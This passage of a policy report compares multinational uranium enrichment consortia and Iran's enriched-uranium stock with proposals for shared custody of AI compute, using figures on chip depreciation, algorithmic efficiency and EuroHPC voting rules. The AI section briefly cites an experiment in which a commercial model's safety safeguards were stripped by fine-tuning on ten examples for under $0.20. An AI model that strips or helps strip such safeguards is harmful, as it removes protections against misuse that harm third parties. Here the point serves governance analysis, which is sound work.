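- dismiss directors who put security, safety or supply at risk
- oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste

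Potential buyers, and officials acting for the other sellers, warned the Dutch that nobody would want shares on these terms. The disagreement was hard to avoid because a buyer pays for the right to run a company, and the Dutch wanted to keep much of that right after the sale.

Hibbs and Rengifo thought the fears of proliferation were exaggerated, because new shareholders would have no seat on the committee that guards centrifuge secrets and the German utilities had never challenged the governments' authority. But they saw a risk that private owners from outside the three countries would press for looser oversight, and they suggested a new agreement setting out what the governments would control.

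In September 2013 the German government told parliament that all the owners were interested in selling, according to Strahlentelex, a German newsletter on radiation.

The URENCO sale process then became less visible to the public. The Bundestag's *Bieterverfahren zum Verkauf der Urananreicherungsanlagen der Firma URENCO* (2014) cites a newspaper report of bidding in October 2014. The Bundestag's *Verkauf von Uranfabriken der URENCO* (2015) records that by March 2015 the German government had confirmed a test of the market but said it had no direct knowledge of the details. Opposition members found this odd because the government shares responsibility for supervising the company. In 2020, members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, were still asking why ministers had decided in 2013 that the state need not keep its shares permanently.

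No sale followed. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (June 2026) still listed the same owners, with a third held in each country. The Dutch conditions are the most likely reason there was no sale, since buyers had objected to them from the start.

### Germany as a buyer

The German government's plan to buy the utilities' one-third stake in Urenco became public on 12 November 2026, during the Bundestag budget committee's final budget session, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026) on the campaign site umweltFAIRaendern. The reported price of €4 billion values the whole company at about €12 billion.

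The government's motive is disputed. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) cites government sources in the newspaper Handelsblatt who wanted to secure European control of a strategic fuel producer that matters to Britain's nuclear deterrent. Critics see a step towards rearmament. Mona Neubaur, the Green minister who oversees the Gronau plant for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, told Wyputta (*Atomare Rüstung*, 2026) that the reports stunned her, and she objected to federal support for a shift from energy to military use.

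Germany can already veto a sale to foreign buyers in the Joint Committee, so keeping them out does not by itself explain the price. Shares would give it a say in Urenco's ordinary business, which the treaty does not. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Urenco itself chose to stop trading with Russian suppliers. According to the questions to the Bundestag, the environment ministry said it had no legal basis to force such a break. As an owner, the government could at least have argued for one on the board.

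Ownership would also give Berlin a direct vote on whether Urenco supports the British plan, but not necessarily a veto, since Britain and the Netherlands would still own two thirds of the company. Germany still could not use the centrifuges for its own weapons. Article VI forbids that regardless of who owns the shares, and would continue to forbid it if Germany left the treaty.

### Kazakhstan sells to Russia

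Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom had two stakes in Russian enrichment. It owned 10% of the international centre at Angarsk and half of a separate company, the Uranium Enrichment Center, which Kazakhstan and Russia set up in 2006 to provide enrichment for Kazatomprom and Russia's Tenex.

The separate company considered expanding capacity at Angarsk in 2009 but put the plan on hold a year later and relied instead on an existing Russian plant at Novouralsk in the Urals. In 2020 Kazatomprom sold all but one of its shares to TVEL, the fuel company of Russia's Rosatom. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* explains that the remaining share would allow Kazatomprom to keep cooperating with Rosatom.

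Kazatomprom could have blocked any ordinary decision when it held half the shares. It now holds one share and cannot block anything unless the company's rules give that share special rights. It left with the money from the sale and a continuing business relationship, while the centrifuges stayed in Russia.

Shares in an enrichment plant are hard to sell to outsiders, so a departing partner often sells to another partner. Italy reduced its stake in Eurodif by selling to France, and Kazatomprom sold to TVEL. Both sales gave more power to the country that already had the plant and the technology. If a German buyer bought RWE and E.ON's third of Urenco, power would not shift in this way, because the shares would stay in German hands.

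### Ukraine's tenth of Angarsk

Russia had hoped to sell more of the Angarsk centre to other countries. When Ukraine bought 10% in October 2010, Rosatom planned to sell up to half the shares, less one, to foreign partners. Later that month its director announced that Mongolia was about to sign an agreement to join. But according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, a chronology of Russian fuel projects, Russia still held 70% after Armenia took its 10% in 2012, and Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia held the rest.

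Armenia paid 2.6 million roubles (about $77,530) for a tenth of the Angarsk company. A tenth of Urenco would cost about €1.2 billion at the price Germany is reportedly willing to pay. Unlike Urenco, which owns thousands of centrifuges, the Angarsk company owned none in its early years, so a partner leaving it then would have had very little capital to recover.

Ukraine depended on Russia for much more than its shares. Under a contract reported in 2012, Ukraine would send natural uranium to be enriched through the Angarsk centre, and TVEL would make the product into fuel assemblies and ship them to Ukraine. The two countries also planned a fuel factory in Ukraine that would use enriched uranium from Angarsk. It was due to start work in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea.

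It is unclear what Ukraine did with its shares after that, or after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The WISE chronology, last updated in November 2021, records no sale or withdrawal by Ukraine and no change in Armenia's stake. Ukraine may still be a shareholder on paper in a company that Russia controls. Kazakhstan was still an active member of the centre when it sold its stake in the separate company in 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, but its present role is less certain.

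Ukraine has found enriched uranium elsewhere, and its nuclear power company, Energoatom, agreed in November 2023 to continue buying from Urenco. Britain has since promised to guarantee a £210 million loan for another two years of supplies, with more than a third of the uranium content coming from Urenco's plant in north-west England, according to World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine*. The loan is worth about 3,600 times what Armenia paid for a tenth of the Angarsk centre. A country in Ukraine's position would lose little by giving up its shares, but it could have to shut down its reactors if no other supplier could replace the fuel.

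## Whether shared supply persuaded states to give up their own plants

Ukraine had considered enriching uranium at home before it bought a tenth of the Angarsk centre, but it never built a plant. The centre's designers wanted this result, and they offered states a dependable supply of fuel in return for leaving enrichment to others. It is hard to show, though, that this offer was the reason Ukraine didn't build one.

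### The 2005 expert group

In June 2004 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed an independent group of experts to study such bargains. The IAEA published their report in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640. The group judged schemes by two criteria. The first was assurance of supply, which covered who guarantees delivery, whether there is a back-up source, and whether the price is competitive. The second was assurance of non-proliferation, meaning how far a scheme reduces the risk that someone will divert or steal material, spread the technology, run a secret plant alongside the joint one, or take over the joint plant and expel the partners.

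The group thought it was hard to assure partners of their supply while also limiting the spread of enrichment knowledge. For instance, giving partners access to the technology makes them more confident of their supply, but it also gives more people the knowledge to build a plant.

The group counted both European consortia as successes. Urenco had shown that a multinational company could work commercially, and its division of expertise made a takeover by one country extremely difficult. The group rated Eurodif higher on non-proliferation, but expected its model to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and had little interest in running a plant. It credited Eurodif with "irrevocable security of supply", but only for the European partners, which excludes Iran.

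Neither Urenco nor Eurodif is good evidence that sharing supply stops states from building their own plants. Urenco's founders gave up separate commercial centrifuge programmes, but each ended up with a large plant on its own soil. Spain stayed in Eurodif and Sweden left, but neither has an enrichment plant, so membership may not be the reason Spain has none.

### Who might be persuaded

The group listed four peaceful motives for building a national plant:

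- to depend less on foreign suppliers
- bad experience with those suppliers
- prestige and benefits to industry
- the hope of enriching more cheaply than existing plants

A supply guarantee deals with the first two, and the group thought other inducements might deal with the third. A guarantee does nothing to dissuade a government that wants a bomb. The group noted that such governments had historically pursued one directly, through dedicated weapons programmes.

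That leaves a fairly small group of states that have reactors, could build an enrichment plant and worry about being cut off from fuel supplies. Most countries with a few reactors have little economic reason to enrich uranium. The National Academies estimate that fresh fuel typically accounts for less than 10% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and an enrichment plant needs a large reactor fleet or export customers to pay for itself.

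Countries can also guard against a cut-off by buying from several suppliers or by keeping a stockpile. The IAEA group cited a Finnish power plant that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. South Korea kept enough fuel and enriched uranium to run its reactors for a year. A country that can do either gains little from a share in someone else's plant.

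### Three countries join Angarsk

Russia approached many governments about the Angarsk centre, but only Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine became members. In May 2007 the head of Russia's atomic energy agency said that five to seven countries were interested. Loukianova names 18 that had joined, were joining or had at least discussed it with Russia by November 2008. Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) still listed the same three members alongside Russia, and no later member is known.

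Apart from Iran, Uzbekistan gave the clearest refusal. Russia argued in July 2007 that Uzbekistan would earn more from enriched uranium than from the raw material. By October Uzbekistan had declined for the time being, and a government source told the news agency Interfax that Uzbekistan had its own view of the matter. Mongolia showed interest but did not join. Talks with Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Finland, Belgium and others also produced no members.

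India already had both enrichment and nuclear weapons. Russia reportedly offered it a stake if nuclear exporters relaxed their rules for India, but then decided that members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which excluded India.

The three that joined had different reasons, and none is a clear case of a state giving up a plant.

**Armenia** had a single nuclear power station and was never likely to enrich uranium. According to *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008), its membership in the Angarsk enrichment centre came with a joint uranium-mining venture, help with safety at the power station and a Russian offer to build a new one. Any of these may have mattered more to Armenia than the centre itself.

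**Kazakhstan** is a more plausible success. It had plenty of uranium and an industry that could have used an enrichment plant, and some observers initially doubted that it would agree to forgo one. Its half of the separate enrichment company with Russia let it take part in the business without having centrifuges at home. It has since sold almost all of that stake and has given no public sign of planning its own plant. But the centre is not known to have caused Kazakhstan to cancel any project.

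Ukraine is the closest example of a state that changed its plans. In January 2007 the trade press reported that it was taking steps towards a national fuel cycle that included enrichment, and that June it signed a memorandum on joining the Angarsk centre. Kazakhstan did not approve Ukraine's entry until January 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). This sequence is consistent with the centre having replaced the national plan, but cost could explain the change equally well. So could domestic politics, since the president and prime minister disagreed about nuclear cooperation with Russia.

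It is also unclear what the centre added. When Ukraine signed its supply contract, it already depended mainly on Russia for enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*. Its share in the centre, a Russian company, could not protect it from a dispute with Russia. Ukraine later ended Russian fuel supplies. Nuclear Engineering International's *Urenco signs long-term fuel deal with Energoatom* (2023) reports that Westinghouse's Swedish factory then became the sole supplier of its fuel assemblies. With Urenco providing the enriched uranium, Ukraine could manage without the centre. In any case, Ukraine could hardly have built an enrichment plant while at war.

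### What members promised

Sources disagree on whether members promised to forgo enrichment at home. Loukianova writes that the centre's charter required this, and that Kazakhstan and Armenia had committed themselves to it. According to Ruchkin, the agreement between Russia and Kazakhstan, the template for later members, contained no specific non-proliferation limits and only noted that Kazakhstan had no enrichment capacity when it signed. Access was "predominantly" for countries not developing enrichment, which allows exceptions. The IAEA describes the centre as a way to provide enrichment without restricting national fuel programmes.

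Perhaps the charter was stricter than the agreement between governments, or the members made political promises outside the agreement. Either way, if Kazakhstan had decided to build its own plant, it might have lost its place in the centre without breaking the agreement.

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan does not require states to give up domestic enrichment, although Ruchkin lists a ban on it among the terms of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's original offer in 2006. The bank might still make a national plant seem unnecessary, but it has no known sales, so any claim about its effect on states' plans is a guess.

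### Suppliers and customers

Ruchkin lists 13 proposals for assuring fuel supplies made between September 2005 and June 2007. Nearly all came from supplier states or their industry, and most required customers to forgo enrichment, reprocessing or both. This condition was unpopular because it would have made permanent the division between countries that enrich uranium and countries that buy the fuel.

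Potential customers told the IAEA that few of them, if any, would give up a right to peaceful technology, because they might need enrichment later even if they did not need it now. They also saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fragile balance that already placed more obligations on countries without nuclear weapons, and they did not want to add to those obligations. They thought export controls and inspections were the right way to stop the technology spreading.

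The suppliers replied that no country was losing any rights. The chairman's summary of an IAEA meeting in September 2006 stated that a supply guarantee should not ask any country to give up rights under the treaty. In June 2007 the G8 leaders added that participation should be voluntary and that members should remain free to buy on the ordinary market. The IAEA's expert group, however, had envisaged that customers would renounce enrichment for at least the length of their supply contracts.

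The suppliers were right about the law, since a state can agree not to use a right without losing it. But their reply did not address the customers' other objection, which was that the arrangement was unequal. A customer would promise not to build a plant while its supplier kept one and could expand it.

Two of the proposals came closer to an answer, but neither has been carried out. Germany suggested a new enrichment plant that the IAEA would run on extraterritorial land, and Austria wanted to put all trade in nuclear fuel under international control. The expert group had considered a binding rule that all sensitive plants must be multinational, and concluded that it would change the basic bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm.

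Five international studies and conferences on sharing the fuel cycle failed between 1975 and 1987, mainly because governments had the same dispute over what a country had to promise before it could take part. The IAEA's bank succeeded after its supporters stopped asking countries for such a promise.

### Iran and the offer of a plant in Russia

Iran was a much harder test of shared supply because it already had an enrichment programme. In November 2005 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, went to Tehran to propose a joint enrichment venture in Russia. Iran would process its uranium as far as uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound, and Russian facilities would convert this into gas and enrich it for Iran's power reactors. Iran would own part of the venture but would have to give up enrichment at home.

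Iran sent mixed signals about the plan, according to Arms Control Today, which suggested that Iran was reluctant because of its experience with Eurodif. A few days before a Russian delegation was due to discuss the plan in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart its own enrichment work. Putin said Iran was welcome in the wider scheme that became Angarsk, but as of late 2008 Iran had apparently never seriously considered joining.

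Russia had offered Iran fuel and a share in a Russian plant. Iran wanted to enrich uranium on its own territory, and a larger share in the plant would not have allowed it to do that.

### A regional consortium in 2025

Joint ownership came up again in the spring of 2025, during talks between Iran and the United States that Oman mediated. Press reports described a consortium in which Iran would enrich uranium with Arab neighbours, usually named as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran was willing to consider partners if the plant was in Iran. The American government said publicly that enrichment in Iran had to stop.

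Location mattered so much because the host government could shut out its partners. If the plant were in Iran, the Iranian government could expel the foreign staff and keep the centrifuges. If it were abroad, Iran would again own part of a plant that another government could stop it from using. The two sides had not agreed on a location when Israel attacked Iran in June, and the United States then also bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

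### The uranium Iran already has

By 2026 the talks had turned to Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium. Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to check how much survived or where it is. A new war, with further air strikes on nuclear sites, began on 28 February 2026.

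Uranium at 60% is very close to weapons grade. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, it has already had about 97% of the separation work needed to reach 93%. Enriching all 440.9 kg on the same assumptions would give:

440.9 × (60 − 0.3)/(93 − 0.3) ≈ 284 kg

At 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for about 11, before losses.

Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's uranium to make a peace deal easier, according to Chapple's *Project Sapphire*. In June, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* described Kazakhstan as a possible third-party custodian. The IAEA's bank could not simply have added the uranium to its stock, because the bank is already full and its agreement with Kazakhstan covers only low-enriched uranium. Iran and Kazakhstan would have needed a new agreement on who owned the uranium, who could use it and whether Iran could ever get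 it back. Transport might have been simpler than for the bank's uranium, since both countries have ports on the Caspian.

For a while Iran seemed open to something like this. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) cites sources who said in September that Iran had proposed diluting its highly enriched uranium and transferring it to a third party.

On 9 November Iran's foreign ministry ruled out transferring its highly enriched uranium to another country under a deal with the United States, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026). Two days later Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would "not remove a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. Al-Monitor's *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the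 country* (2026) reported the same refusal. The Lebanese channel Al-Manar reported it again, citing the foreign ministry, apparently at the end of November, and no later change is known.

Reports of the September offer rely on unnamed sources, while the refusal is official. Iran may have changed its mind, or it may be holding out for better terms. Rezaei also denied that any talks with Washington were taking place.

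| Offer | What Iran would have owned | Where | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian venture, 2005 | Part of the venture | Russia | The right to enrich at home |
| Regional consortium, 2025 | Part of the venture | Unsettled | Location, and with it enrichment in Iran |
| Custody of its uranium, 2026 | Terms not public | A third country, possibly Kazakhstan | Location of the stock |

Ownership was not the main obstacle in any of the three, at least in public. But it is unclear from Iran's refusals why it wanted to keep the plants and the uranium at home. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would refuse to send them abroad, but a government that remembered Eurodif and did not want to give up its main bargaining asset during a war might also refuse.

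The National Academies had hoped that good offers would help distinguish governments that wanted a weapons option from those that wanted only fuel, because a country that turned down assured fuel could no longer justify its own plant by the fear of being cut off. A refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons motive if peaceful states often refuse too. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to want a weapons option or only fuel, and that a state wanting the option always refuses. If one in five peaceful states would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a weapons motive from 50% to 83%. If four in five would refuse, the probability rises only to 56%.

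Of the 17 countries other than Iran, 14 stayed out of the Angarsk centre. Most of them were not building enrichment plants and may have had no use for the centre, so that figure is a poor guide to a state like Iran. But because staying out was normal, suspicion about Iran has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, far more than power reactors need.

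## How AI compute differs from uranium

Any of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% that survived the air strikes is as useful today as when inspectors last measured it eighteen months ago. AI chips stored for that long would have lost much of their value to newer chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that uranium and AI chips both lead to products with safe and harmful uses, need large investments and have a numerical measure of quality, such as enrichment level or operations per watt. But the nuclear arrangements also relied on physical properties of uranium that chips lack.

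| Property of AI compute | Nuclear mechanism it weakens | Nuclear mechanism it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lose value within years | A reserve kept in storage | Joint production, since the host needs its partners' money again and again |
| Partners use the chips remotely | Stockpiling at home against a cut-off | Choosing a host for its neutrality, even if it is landlocked |
| Anyone with access can copy the weights | Material accounting and limits on use after delivery | Drawing rights, once a partner has its copy |
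| Companies hold most of the secrets | Pooling of technology by governments | Black-box supply |
| Better algorithms reduce the need for chips | Fixed limits and control of equipment | None |

### A reserve that loses value

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30% a year. If so, replacing a chip's performance after t years costs 0.7^t of the original price, which is 34% after three years and 8% after seven, the age of the IAEA's fuel bank. Second-hand prices may hold up better during a shortage, but the trend makes storing chips very expensive. Chips worth $300 million, the value of Russia's uranium reserve at Angarsk in 2011, would lose about $90 million in their first year, while the reserve costs Russia less than $1 million a year to maintain.

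A reserve of compute would therefore have to be a right to take over chips that other people are using. The custodian would rent the chips out in normal times, on condition that users give them up in an emergency. This is closer to keeping spare enrichment capacity at Urenco than to storing uranium at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

The short life of chips also gives partners some protection against the host. Eurodif's plant ran for more than thirty years, and once Iran had paid its share, it had no further payments to withhold. Partners in a compute facility would have to pay for new chips every few years and could refuse if the host cheated them. A host that expelled them would be left with ageing equipment, and the countries that make the chips could decline to replace it. But the host might not need the chips for long, because a large training run takes only months.

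### No trains, but no stockpile either

A partner can use a distant data centre by sending only data across borders. The IAEA needed agreements with Russia and China before it could fill its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, whereas a compute facility there would need power and good network connections. If the facility had several connections, no single neighbour could isolate it.

None of those connections would help if the host switched off the building. A country whose uranium supplier cuts it off still has the fuel in its reactor and any it has stored. Nobody can store computing time, so a compute partner would lose access the same day, and its unfinished work and data might be stuck inside the facility. The host could also slow a partner's jobs and blame maintenance. Eurodif's customers could check the quantity they received by weighing it. A compute partner could time a standard calculation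 to show that the service had slowed, but not that the host had slowed it on purpose.

Using AI compute remotely also means sending data to the host. A uranium order reveals little beyond how much a country needs and when, but a health ministry or an army that runs its work on foreign chips may have to trust the host with its records.

Sites in several countries would reduce these risks, as Urenco's plants do for its partners, but few countries have the chips. According to research that Gomes cites, 39 countries host public cloud regions, but only 30 of them offer GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%.

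### A product that can't be returned

A facility can run a model and give partners its answers, or it can give them the model's weights. A reactor uses up its fuel, so its owner has to return to a supplier, but a partner with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own chips indefinitely. France could not have withheld Iran's tenth of Eurodif's output in 1991 if that output had been model weights Iran had already downloaded. The host could still withhold later and better models.

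The accounting that inspectors use at enrichment plants would not detect the copying of model weights. Inspectors check that the uranium fed into a plant equals the product plus the waste (F = P + W), so diverted uranium shows up as a shortfall. Copying weights removes nothing, so an inspector could count every chip and disk in the facility and find none missing.

Conditions on use would be equally hard to enforce. A country that buys from the IAEA's bank must ask before enriching the uranium further, and it would need centrifuges to do so. By contrast, Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A partner that received a model's weights for medical research could retrain them for another purpose at almost no cost.

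A shared AI facility can limit the spread of model weights by keeping them and providing only answers, but its partners then depend on the host and its network. The IAEA's 2005 expert group found a similar conflict between assuring partners' supply and limiting the spread of enrichment knowledge. The conflict is sharper with AI because the product itself, the model weights, can spread.

### Three sets of secrets

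Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands could pool their centrifuge designs because each government controlled its own country's secrets. In AI, different companies hold most of the secrets. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, write that Nvidia dominates chip design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. AI developers hold the training methods and the weights. The Treaty of Almelo required free licences for centrifuge technology, but a government could offer its partners the same for AI only if the companies agreed or a law compelled them.

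A joint facility would expose chip design least. It would buy finished chips, as cloud companies do, and a partner that took one apart would still lack the factories to make more. This is close to black-box supply, though the protection comes mainly from how hard chips are to manufacture.

Training methods are at greater risk if the partners train a model together than if the facility only rents computing time to developers who bring their own code. Engineers from a partner government who worked on training runs for months could learn a great deal about these methods, which companies guard closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR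 had found most informative, because it might help other developers.

The facility has to handle the weights, because the chips need them to train or run a model. In 2024, Belfield cited an assessment that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Security may have improved since then. A theft of weights would also do damage faster than Khan's theft did, because Pakistan had to build centrifuges from the drawings he stole, whereas someone who stole weights would only need enough chips to run them.

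### The same result with fewer chips

Producing a kilogram of weapons uranium takes the same amount of separation work, measured in separative work units (SWU), whichever machine does it. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion but need the same number of SWU. AI training has no known minimum of this kind, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations.

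Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, a family of open models, because each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

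e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain. The factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama generation is used to set k. A second method, which tracks the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, gives a factor of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model falls quickly.

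| Years later | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | 44 |

A site with 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but 890 chips would fit into an ordinary data centre and be much easier to get. Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly the number required after one year in the middle column.

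AI models would keep improving even if the number of chips were frozen. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone could supply about 0.3 of those units. A custodian that stopped all growth in training compute might therefore slow progress by less than half.

### Recent figures from Anthropic

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published internal data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had been much higher.

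A treaty that used 10^26 FLOPs, the usual threshold for closer scrutiny in 2024, to decide which training runs go under joint custody would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. Anthropic now supports a regulatory threshold of 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but that threshold might also soon be out of date. The Treaty of Washington took about two and a half years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls roughly 90-fold in that time.

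Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace themselves partly by limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, which later teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If custody covered only pretraining, a partner could take an unfinished model elsewhere and make it much more capable.

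The pace may also have changed since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress on measures of capability has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### How long custody could hold

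Suppose an outside group has 1% of the compute that today's best model required, and can use every new algorithm. At a sixfold annual improvement, it could match that model after

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

Custody of research chips could lengthen this delay, because developers need compute to test new algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

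(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If an agreement cut research compute everywhere to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35% of its earlier speed. The outside group would then need about seven years. But the agreement would have to cover nearly all the world's research chips, not just those in one shared facility.

Small groups may also benefit less from new algorithms than the estimate of 2.6 years assumes. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

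Anthropic's disclosure has already prompted debate about treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that unmonitored chips may already be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's figure covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, and that the most dangerous capabilities may still need larger training runs. If Nesov is right, custodians have more time, but the compute needed to train dangerous models will keep falling. A custodian with more chips can use the same new algorithms to stay ahead of outsiders, but it can't keep any particular capability from them indefinitely.

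### Which objections matter for joint custody

Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy. It has no equivalent of enriched uranium that a group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. They accept that a few companies dominate chip production today, but expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. They would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

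Belfield draws the opposite conclusion from the same supply chain, because many of its steps have far fewer manufacturers than the trade in nuclear equipment. The disagreement is largely about how long this concentration will last and how well exporters can prevent smuggling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, supports Belfield's view that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, but warns that this concentration of production is coming to an end.

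Hatz found further objections in the literature: software is hard to detect, companies lead the field, governments disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we learn something by finding out why it would fail. Material accounting, which fails for model weights, is a good example. But this is a reason to study nuclear history, and Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to copying its institutions. Hatz also reviewed only works that used the nuclear record to draw lessons for AI, so the review is poor evidence of how often the comparison misleads.

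Horowitz and Kahn's objection that nobody can keep AI from outsiders weakens the case for joint custody less than the case for a worldwide ban. Urenco's three founding states never had a monopoly on enrichment, and A. Q. Khan took some of their designs to Pakistan, yet none of the three gained control of the company. Partners who mainly want protection from each other need to control only the chips they own together. If they also want to stop everyone else from training powerful models, the objection applies in full.

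Concentrated chip production helps the partners by making it harder for outsiders to build a rival facility, but it also gives the countries that supply the chips the kind of power over the partners that France had at Eurodif. Because chips need replacing every few years, those countries could use that power repeatedly.

Governments that disagree about AI's dangers could still build a joint facility. The governments that started Urenco and Eurodif wanted fuel and had no shared plan to stop proliferation. Governments that want affordable computing time could cooperate for similarly practical reasons.

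AI compute has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, which makes shared custody harder. Eurodif's governments could ban weapons-grade uranium, and a sample from a cylinder would show how enriched the uranium was. A single training run may produce a model that can both design medicines and break into computer networks, and counting the run's operations can't distinguish between these uses. AI capability also increases gradually, so no amount of compute is equivalent to the 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb. The partners would have to judge each project by what the model might do, probably before training began.

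## Votes and computing time in shared AI facilities

The partners in a shared AI facility would have to settle who may use the chips, for how long and for what. European governments have already settled who may use their joint supercomputers and for how long. Anyone proposing to develop AI jointly also has to settle what the chips may be used for, and decide what to do about the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips.

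### Half the votes for the EU

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body that buys supercomputers with EU and national money. EuroHPC's slides list the European Commission, 38 Participating States and three private members on its board. Under the 2021 regulation (available on EUR-Lex), private members have no vote. The EU has half the votes and cannot split them, and every decision also needs support from the states.

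| Decision | Support needed besides the EU's vote |
|---|---|
| Admitting members, the administrative budget, access rules for the EU's computing time | Half of the Participating States, with one vote each |
| Plans for new machines and the choice of host | 55% of the EU countries taking part, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine, and its later sale or transfer | Half of the states' votes, weighted by what each contributed to the machine |

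The EU can therefore block any decision, but it needs some of the states' votes to pass one. The threshold in the last row is 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. The EU holds 50%, so the states have to supply another 25%, which is half of their own total. A country that provided more than half of the states' contribution could block the machine's sale by itself.

Most of the states on the board also belong to the EU, so they probably worry less about its veto than they would if a single government held it.

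### Computing time at LUMI

EuroHPC owns its largest machines and pays up to half the cost of buying and running them. The host country, or a group of countries, pays the rest. The EU gets computing time in proportion to its payment, up to half the total, and the contributing countries share the rest.

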